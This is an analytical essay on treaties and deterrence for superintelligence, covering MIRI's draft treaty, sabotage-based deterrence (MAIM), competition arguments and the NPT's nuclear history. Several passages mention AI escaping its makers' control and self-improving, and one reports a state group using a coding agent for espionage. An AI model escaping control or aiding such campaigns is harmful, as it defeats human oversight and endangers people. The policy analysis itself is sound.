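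Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where power over AI lies, and argue that a small council can respond faster. They leave open which other states might join the council. The excluded states in a tiered treaty would gain in that the powerful states had given up the same thing they had, but they would still object to who makes the rules.

Countries that refused to join would fare much worse. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that need supervision, and parties would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else. If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its project or destroy its hardware by military force. They could also use these measures against a party that cheated. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or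 disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

### Whether the leaders would sign

The obvious objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept such a treaty. The precedents that Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed are discouraging, and President Trump was still saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Abecassis and three co-authors, who drafted the treaty, concede that the political will does not exist, but argue that leaders would find it if they understood the danger, because no state gains from a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control. In its summary, MIRI adds that political will often seems to be missing until a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support creates it. Abecassis compares the treaty to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

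They do not expect the two countries to sign it immediately. In their scenario, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin to track their own chips. They then set up secure communication channels and notify each other before large training runs. Binding limits come after the two have tested ways to verify them. The early steps would require little sacrifice and could be useful even if binding limits never followed.

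This answer depends heavily on leaders sharing MIRI's view of the danger. A government that put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent, and expected great military benefits from superintelligence, might understand the argument and still refuse. Katzke and Futerman's case depends less on that view, because the risks of war and of losing domestic freedom could also persuade a government that doubts the risk of extinction. But their argument about war persuades only people who think superintelligence would be decisive.

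Pressure might come from other countries instead. On the forum LessWrong, Eva B proposes that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including superpowers, from developing superintelligence. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and software with countries that stayed outside a system of verified limits like MIRI's. Middle powers have some leverage through their part in the chip supply chain, but using it against the United States would put a close economic and military relationship at risk.

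### Whether outsiders would overtake them

A second objection is that states outside the treaty would carry on and eventually overtake those inside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. A cap on the leaders would therefore fail without non-proliferation, so their proposal has to include much of what supporters of a tiered treaty want.

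In a separate reply to this objection, MIRI relies first on the same chip-making chokepoints as Belfield. Because its coalition would include China, the United States and their close allies, it could cut off almost everyone else from new chips, and the chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions and, eventually, sabotage.

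MIRI hopes for participation at least as wide as the NPT's. But four states acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty or after leaving it, and MIRI believes that one reckless superintelligence project could make everyone else's caution futile. The coalition would have to stop such a project by force if nothing else worked, and force would be most dangerous against a state with nuclear weapons, such as Russia. Denying chips to Russia would be much safer than bombing its data centres, so the plan depends on the chip controls working.

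Those controls may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make it possible, in the long run, to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. MIRI accepts that outside research could erode the coalition's advantage, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years. It also warns that each year without a treaty makes control harder, as algorithms improve and more chips spread.

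## The view that no treaty should limit the leading states

Supporters of NPT+ and MIRI's treaty drafters disagree about how tightly to bind the United States and China, but both groups want the two countries to sign an agreement. Other writers want no treaty that limits what the leaders build, and they make two separate arguments. The deterrence argument is that the two powers will restrain each other without an agreement, because each can threaten to sabotage a rival that comes too close to superintelligence. The competition argument is that the United States should not restrain itself at all, because China would break a treaty that America would keep.

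### How deterrence by sabotage would work

The deterrence argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Their strategy has three parts. The first is competitiveness, which means strengthening a country's own economy and armed forces through AI. The second is non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors such as terrorists, who might use a capable AI hacker or virologist to cause a catastrophe that was once beyond them. The third is deterrence among the great powers.

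This kind of non-proliferation is narrower than a tiered treaty's, since it does not require countries such as France or India to promise to give up frontier AI. The authors also reject two bolder plans. They expect a moratorium to fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. They expect an American crash programme for a monopoly on superintelligence to provoke rival countries.

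Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It would work in four steps:

1. A state detects that a rival is making such a bid. The clearest sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement.
2. The state decides that it cannot wait. If the rival keeps control of the resulting superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
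3. The state climbs an escalation ladder. It starts with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, moves to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres, and at the top threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each rung gives the rival a chance to back down.
4. Both sides foresee all this, so neither makes the bid.

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that it therefore does not matter whether a state could strike back after being hit, or whether the victim could prove who sabotaged it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme by force.

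Proponents of this view think leading states already have the means and motive to sabotage each other's AI projects. The hardware for frontier AI costs billions of dollars and fills buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Spies and military hackers already watch rivals and prepare attacks, so they could begin sabotage without a new doctrine.

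A threat of sabotage alone could still cause a war by accident, so "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, attaches conditions. States should tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They should learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services, and build large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few civilians. They should not fortify those sites, because a rival could take that as preparation for a bid for dominance. More openness, and eventually inspections, would reduce each side's dependence on spies.

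The last condition brings MAIM close to a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja say minimal versions need no new treaties, but more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They expect deterrence to lead to these measures, because wary rivals will not accept a halt until they can detect violations and stop them. They therefore disagree with MIRI partly about order, since they put the threat first and any agreement later.

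### Whether a rival could see the bid coming

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later helped draft MIRI's treaty, tested the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a state cannot get what it wants without crossing the line, its rival can monitor the line, and both know where it is. Two more are that the rival is able and willing to carry out its threat. The last two are that the penalty outweighs the gain and that the target's leaders respond to penalties.

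Abecassis thinks the red line is the weakest part. A line drawn at recursion comes very late, and a state could cross it quickly because the same AI agents that write ordinary software can also do AI research. A state could also cross it gradually, since AI takes over research a little at a time and no single step looks worth a war. Moving the line back to the development of models that could automate research doesn't solve this, because almost any better programming model is also a better AI researcher.

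Events since then support him. Coding agents play a growing role in AI engineering, and the technology investor Charles Ferguson reports in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that in June 2026 Anthropic expressed concern that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement. Abecassis asked in 2025 why governments were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. That question is harder to answer now, although the public would not see a covert campaign.

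Jason Ross Arnold focuses on detection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. A state could miss such a breakthrough. It could also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Closer spying is not a simple fix, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the technology too, and the rival has strong reasons to respond with secrecy and disinformation.

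Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Talks between governments, and small acts of sabotage if talks failed, could gradually show where the limits are.

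The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because everybody notices a cyberattack that blacks out a country, while the move from AI-assisted to fully automated research happens gradually inside a company's computers.

They are more convincing when they say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. A frightened government might attack on bad information even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But this shows only that MAIM may be no worse than an unmanaged race. To be stable, MAIM needs openness that rivals lack, and Abecassis points out that the problem is circular. The threat of sabotage would push a rival to accept inspections, but a state cannot make a precise threat until inspections have shown it what the rival is doing.

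Abecassis would avoid the circularity by drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor those more easily. But this would prevent advanced AI development altogether, much as MIRI's treaty would, instead of letting development continue alongside deterrence.

### Whether the threat would hold between nuclear powers

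A state that detected a bid in time would still have to be able to stop it. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved version of a model if someone corrupts it. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has taken part in, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept going, more slowly.

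Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates a critique he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a simpler objection from the critique, that the threat of sabotage might fail to deter because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try.

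Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. A rival that fortified its sites and refused all talks would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a rival, but it is much weaker than the claim that no power would dare to try. Slowing a rival also gives little protection against losing control of AI unless someone uses the extra time to make AI safer.

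A more damaging problem is that the victim could deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and argue that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Some of their comparisons fail because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. But they also note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader who ordered a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to consider that risk, and a missile strike on a data centre would be riskier still. The vague American threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as proof that deterrence works could therefore also deter China from carrying out MAIM.

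China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, particularly if they doubted that superintelligence would bring domination. Wildeford and Delaney think they might well doubt it, since China could stay only months behind or steal the leading model, and could protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and say that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

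Mazarr fears that both sides might believe the threat so strongly that they would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, and he and his co-authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, work through three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state into a preventive war and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. They also find such a war more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If they are right, MAIM is less likely to go wrong than Mazarr fears, but it would also restrain states less, because they would be less willing to attack at the point where MAIM depends on their doing so.

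Some critics of MAIM do not want to replace it with a treaty that limits AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country complete power over another. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while America keeps pace, improves its intelligence, and makes its society and data centres harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting its progress. This advice on data centres is the opposite of MAIM's, which depends on leaving them exposed. Mazarr's plan depends heavily on his forecast, because if AI research suddenly sped up, the promise not to attack would be under the most strain when it mattered most.

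### The case that China would cheat

People who make the competition argument neither expect nor want rivals to restrain each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control for two reasons. First, American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored it. Second, China is behind in models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

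They cite as precedents Germany, which violated the Treaty of Versailles between the wars, and the Soviet Union, which had a poor record on arms treaties. They add that treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons covered, so the side that cheated learned more about them than the side that complied.

In Germany's case, Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the other parties knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. Their evidence about China is more indirect. They cite its evasion of trade agreements, and Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Neither shows how China would treat a technology it feared. Cheating on trade benefits a country at its partners' expense, but a country that cheats on an AI limit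 also risks losing control of what it builds. Whether China would cheat therefore depends partly on how seriously its leaders take that risk, which Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss.

Their picture of America is also too simple, because the United States can leave a treaty openly, even if it may be hard for it to break one in secret. Ferguson recounts how the first Trump administration abandoned the 2015 agreement that had sharply constrained Iran's nuclear programme. That agreement was easier to abandon because it was never a ratified treaty, but Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask how long the United States would stay in a treaty it signed.

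Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea everything it can, including chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people. They cite estimates that Western control of the key technologies will last five to ten years, and believe strict enforcement could achieve the longer figure. (These estimates appear in a section that, the authors disclose, Claude largely wrote.)

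The same section describes Singapore charging three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take such leaks as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty. But the leaks also undermine their own plan a little, because it depends on stopping them without any help from China.

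In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published in the online magazine Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, which would use American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. They note that China declined to endorse even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. They also doubt that countries with different values could agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, since people within one country often cannot.

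That last point counts against the broad statements of principle that McBride and Thierer mostly discuss, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. It does not apply to a limit on computation, which the parties could measure without agreeing about values. McBride and Thierer do address something like a tiered treaty. They say that even if only a handful of countries could build frontier AI, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code that neither companies nor governments would grant. A later section discusses how well inspectors could manage without that access.

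Ferguson, who discloses investments in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, shares their pessimism. He thinks neither the United States nor China will accept limits on the race to AGI, particularly while Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and private companies pursue it too. A tiered treaty would exclude those other states from the race, which would remove one obstacle if their pursuit of AGI is what makes the leaders refuse limits.

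### Whether giving up regulation buys security

The competition argument depends on the premise that speed makes a country safer, which the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes on national-security grounds. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained on a rival does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing any risk. He argues that this belief makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows developers appreciably, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than rushing takes away.

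He cites a public ranking, based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The gaps narrowed even though private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

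Those figures exaggerate the convergence. Scores on a test like MMLU bunch together once the best models have nearly mastered it, and Chinese models still trail on Epoch AI's broader index. But the lag has stayed short despite a huge difference in spending, which is most of what Abiri needs to show. His argument would fail if AI began to automate its own development. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country could then turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Katzke and Futerman think developers would also be most likely to lose control in that scenario.

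On the burden of regulation, Abiri points out that China regulates AI too. Since 2023 it has required security assessments and content controls for generative AI, and Chinese media blamed those rules for holding back Baidu's ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months. Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft, however, apparently to help the industry. The rules show that Beijing will slow its own companies when it wants to, but they are largely about political control of content, so they don't show that it would do the same to honour a treaty. Abiri also claims that good regulation often speeds up innovation, but this is less well supported, since much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules.

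The last condition matters most for the question of catastrophe. Abiri argues that a country that drops its safeguards makes itself easier to attack with cyber weapons and disinformation in the near term. In the medium term, it weakens checks, such as screening DNA orders, that help keep small groups from getting biological weapons. In the long term, it gives developers more reason to deploy AGI that they cannot control. Winning the race does not protect a country from these dangers if its enemies gain the dangerous capability a few months later.

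These arguments support regulating at home. A reader could accept them and still oppose a treaty, preferring American safety laws combined with strict export controls. But they also make a treaty easier to accept, because if a country would benefit from adopting limits alone, adopting them alongside its rival is not a sacrifice.

### What the two arguments imply for a tiered treaty

Deterrence by sabotage depends on the United States and China staying roughly level in AI. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, argued that a state is alarmed by the gap between its own AI and its rival's, so neither side would have much reason to attack if both expected the gap to stay small. Without requiring a cap, a tiered treaty with both countries in the upper tier could help with that by giving the two governments a place to agree on red lines and the siting of data centres.

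Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as a country with a weak AI programme that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models. A treaty that formally barred Russia from frontier AI while allowing two other powers to continue would give it more reason to lose that hope.

Dodge and Hochberg's position rules out a treaty that recognises China as a permitted state. They also want to keep frontier AI from spreading, but China is the first country they would exclude, and they would use export controls that do not need its consent. They want an American lead that China cannot challenge, which is exactly what rivals are expected to sabotage under MAIM.

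The United States therefore could not follow both policies at once, though the public case for MAIM sometimes obscures this. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt describe MAIM as a framework to "maintain strategic advantage" and to restrict rivals' ambitions. A threat of sabotage that restrained only China would leave the United States free to bid for dominance, and China would have strong reason to respond with sabotage or by racing faster.

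## What the nuclear powers did after 1968

The doubt about a tiered AI treaty rests on the half-right claim that the NPT left its nuclear members free to race and that they did. The world's nuclear arsenals grew for 18 years after the treaty opened for signature in 1968, then shrank by more than 80 per cent over the next 40. The NPT had little to do with the growth and played only a modest part in the decline.

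### Arsenals before and after the treaty

The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, the year before the United States signed the NPT, according to *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley 2025), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. In 1968 the United States had about 29,500 warheads, according to declassified American figures, and the Soviet Union had between 9,000 and 10,000 by most estimates. By 1986 the American stockpile had fallen to about 23,000, but the Soviet one had roughly quadrupled, to about 40,000. The world total peaked that year at about 70,300, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025), a running estimate from the Federation of American Scientists.

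| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | About 29,500 | 9,000 to 10,000 | Almost 40,000 |
| 1986 | About 23,000 | About 40,000 | About 70,300 |
| 1997 | 10,950 | 24,000 | 36,060 |
| 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 12,187 |

The figures are not fully comparable, because some count only warheads available for use, while others include retired ones awaiting dismantlement. This difference probably explains most of the 1986 gap between the superpowers' stockpiles and the world total. The 2026 figures also include retired warheads. The United States has about 3,700 warheads available for use and Russia about 4,400.

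Arsenal sizes over the treaty's first two decades support the critics. The Soviet Union signed a treaty that committed it to negotiate an early end to the arms race, then built the largest arsenal any country has had. The decline in the American arsenal is poor evidence of restraint, because it began before the treaty and came largely from retiring older short-range and air-defence weapons.

Most of the later fall in warhead numbers came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, though Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit recent arms control agreements instead. Norris and Kristensen, in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, put the 1997 total at about half the 1986 peak. The United States alone dismantled more than 13,000 warheads between 1990 and 2013.

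The decline has almost ended. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that about 9,745 warheads were available for use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired long ago. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number of usable warheads increased in 2025 for the ninth year in a row.

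### What the totals leave out

In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Over the 1970s the number of American long-range warheads more than doubled, while the number of long-range missiles hardly changed. This growth doesn't show in the total number of American warheads because the United States was retiring thousands of short-range weapons at the same time. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in the middle of the decade.

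Warheads also became more accurate, which matters most against missiles in hardened underground silos. Halving a warhead's typical miss distance increases its destructive power against a silo about as much as making the explosion eight times larger. A smaller arsenal could therefore be more threatening than the larger one it replaced. Kristensen and colleagues say that comparing today's totals with those of the 1950s is like comparing apples and oranges.

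The totals also don't show how quickly a country could use its weapons. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, put the launch time for missiles on high alert at 5 to 15 minutes after an order.

Britain, France and China built far fewer warheads than the superpowers. Kristensen and Norris estimate that the world had built more than 125,000 warheads by 2013, and that the seven countries other than the superpowers accounted for only 3 per cent of them. Britain's arsenal peaked at about 500 in the 1970s. France had some 540 warheads in 1992, and China had only about 250 in 2013.

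France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, so for its first 24 years the treaty placed no obligations on two of the five states it recognised as nuclear powers. No other treaty capped their arsenals, yet they built hundreds of warheads while the superpowers built tens of thousands. They wanted enough weapons to retaliate and did not try to match Washington or Moscow, so permission to have the weapons did not by itself cause a race on the superpowers' scale.

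### Why extra warheads came to be worth less

A second-strike force can survive a surprise nuclear attack and still do unbearable damage in return. Submarines at sea are the most dependable kind, because an attacker cannot expect to find them all. Once both sides have such a force, neither can gain by attacking first, and having more warheads than the other side matters much less.

In the 1960s, analysts working for Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, calculated that a retaliatory strike would destroy about 76 per cent of Soviet industry if 400 one-megaton warheads reached their targets. Using 800 would destroy only about 77 per cent, because the first 400 would already have hit the main industrial cities. According to Caughley, the superpowers similarly recognised that adding weapons did not make them safer if the other side did the same. The arms race first slowed after that,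 with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements of 1972.

But the Soviet stockpile grew for another 14 years, so this recognition did not stop the race. One reason is that each side aimed many of its warheads at the other's weapons, so each new missile gave the other side's planners a new target and a reason to ask for more warheads.

Extra warheads lose their value only as long as a retaliatory force can survive an attack and reach its targets. Two technologies threatened that. The first was MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, so it gains nothing. A missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos at two warheads each, so striking first starts to look worthwhile.

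The second was missile defence. A country that could shoot down the few missiles left after its own first strike might hope to escape retaliation. Its rival would then have reason to build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives this as a reason the superpowers agreed to limit such systems. The limits therefore helped keep extra warheads from becoming useful again.

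### Which agreements restrained the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, accepted a series of limits on their nuclear weapons. The NPT played a larger part in some of these than in others.

| Agreement | What it limited | What became of it | The NPT's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Still in force | None, since it came first |
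| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | ABM Treaty ended in 2002 | Probably hastened the talks |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of medium range | Ended in 2019 | Little or none |
| START I, 1991 | Deployed long-range warheads and the missiles and bombers to carry them | Expired in 2009 | Helped to bring it into force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Never entered into force | Substantial |
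| New START, 2010 | The same weapons as START I, at lower levels | Expired in February 2026 | Little |

SALT has the closest link in time to the NPT. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, the United States proposed limits on missile defences in 1967, and the Soviet Union asked that the talks also cover offensive weapons. On 1 July 1968, at the signing of the NPT, President Johnson announced that the two countries had agreed to negotiate. The talks began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972.

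The United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms control agreements in 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, usually called the ABM Treaty, allowed each country two defended areas with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. In the treaty's preamble, the two governments describe themselves as "mindful of their obligations under article VI" of the NPT. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

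The NPT probably helped here, because the superpowers were asking other countries to give up the bomb and needed to offer something in return. But the American proposal was older than the treaty, and both governments had other reasons to avoid an expensive contest in missile defence. The freeze covered launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so MIRVs multiplied, much as better algorithms would keep improving AI models under a compute cap.

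The INF Treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces owed much less to the NPT. It came out of a crisis over missiles in Europe. President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty, which included provisions for verification and was the first agreement to eliminate a whole class of American and Soviet weapons. Caughley reports that the two leaders also agreed not to seek military superiority.

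The NPT had a practical role in START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 long-range warheads each under agreed counting rules. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the treaty was signed in July 1991, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia. Russia would not bring START I into force until the other three had joined the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. Ukraine was the last to join, in December 1994. The NPT gave these countries a recognised status and kept the number of nuclear powers from growing while the two largest were making their deepest cuts. This partly supports the claim of Emery-Xu and colleagues that the NPT helped to make START possible, though not in the way they describe.

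START did not require most of the cuts. Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required countries to destroy warheads, and have not covered short-range weapons or warheads in storage. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. The end of the Cold War explains these decisions better than any agreement.

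New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each country up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Their presidents signed it a few weeks before the 2010 NPT review conference, so they could present it there as progress on Article VI. But the treaty mainly continued a process that the two countries had begun for their own reasons.

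### A deal against newcomers

The NPT required the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate while they were still building weapons against each other. In "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (Journal of Politics, 2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the treaty as a deal between the superpowers to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

In their account, both superpowers had learned from the early spread of nuclear weapons that it disrupted their alliances. France was pulling away from American leadership in NATO, and China had broken with the Soviet Union. Both wanted to stop further spread, but neither wanted to do the policing alone. Acting together let them share the work and reassured each that the other would not take advantage by helping its allies get nuclear weapons.

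Even two superpowers could not coerce every country, however, so most had to comply willingly. They did so partly because they expected the superpowers to keep their neighbours from getting the bomb too. Coe and Vaynman support the theory with evidence of collusion in the negotiation and enforcement of the NPT, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially, which earlier studies had not found.

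The United States and the Soviet Union could collude to limit the spread of nuclear weapons without restraining themselves, and in the 1970s they did. After India's nuclear test in 1974, they helped found what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to common limits on sensitive exports. In the same years, both were fitting multiple warheads to their missiles.

In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that Coe and Vaynman give too much weight to France and China. He puts more weight on Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and on strategic parity, the point at which each superpower was vulnerable to the other. He argues that parity forced both to accept the status quo and find a way to stabilise Europe. He adds that when non-proliferation conflicted with wider Cold War strategy, both superpowers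 put strategy first, as Washington did when it set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme.

Coe and Vaynman's account implies that two rivals can agree to exclude others as soon as newcomers trouble them both, even in the middle of a race. On Nuti's account, the rivals must first accept that neither can win. A tiered AI treaty might then have to wait until Washington and Beijing had stopped hoping for a decisive lead, when they would already have less reason to race.

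Both explanations can be partly true. The superpowers had begun serious work on the NPT by 1965, when the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could already do terrible damage to the United States, so the larger American arsenal did not make the United States secure.

### Article VI in law and in practice

In 1996 the International Court of Justice read Article VI more strictly than its loose wording suggests. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the main finding about use. But *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the United Nations' summary of the opinion, records that they agreed unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament.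 The court described this as a duty to achieve "a precise result", not just to negotiate.

Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the court set no deadline. It also observed that any realistic search for disarmament needs the cooperation of all states, which gives each nuclear power an excuse to wait for the others.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to meet their duty to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the obligation, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case, the only one of the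 three against a member of the NPT, the judges split eight to eight and the president's casting vote decided it.

Excluded states had more influence in 1995, when the parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty. The nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent. In return for agreeing, the other members obtained a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, stronger five-yearly reviews, and a list of disarmament goals. These included a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.

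Four days after the extension, China tested a nuclear device, and France resumed its own tests that September. Even so, negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and France and China ended their announced test programmes that year. The treaty has never entered into force because certain countries must ratify it first, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not. The talks on nuclear material produced no treaty. The promise with a date therefore came closest to being kept, and the excluded states won it at the one moment when they could have refused the extension the nuclear powers wanted.

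The nuclear powers did less to carry out later promises. At the 2000 review conference, all the parties endorsed 13 practical steps towards disarmament, including keeping the ABM Treaty. NTI records that the American withdrawal from that treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force.

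The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, as did the one that closed on 22 May 2026. According to Perry World House, the 2026 conference failed even after its president cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Disarmament was not the only cause. The 2015 meeting broke down over the Middle East, and Russia blocked the 2022 text because it referred to a Ukrainian nuclear power station. But NTI's *Three Strikes* attributes the pattern to a deeper problem, which is that the treaty's bargain looks increasingly one-sided to the states without nuclear weapons.

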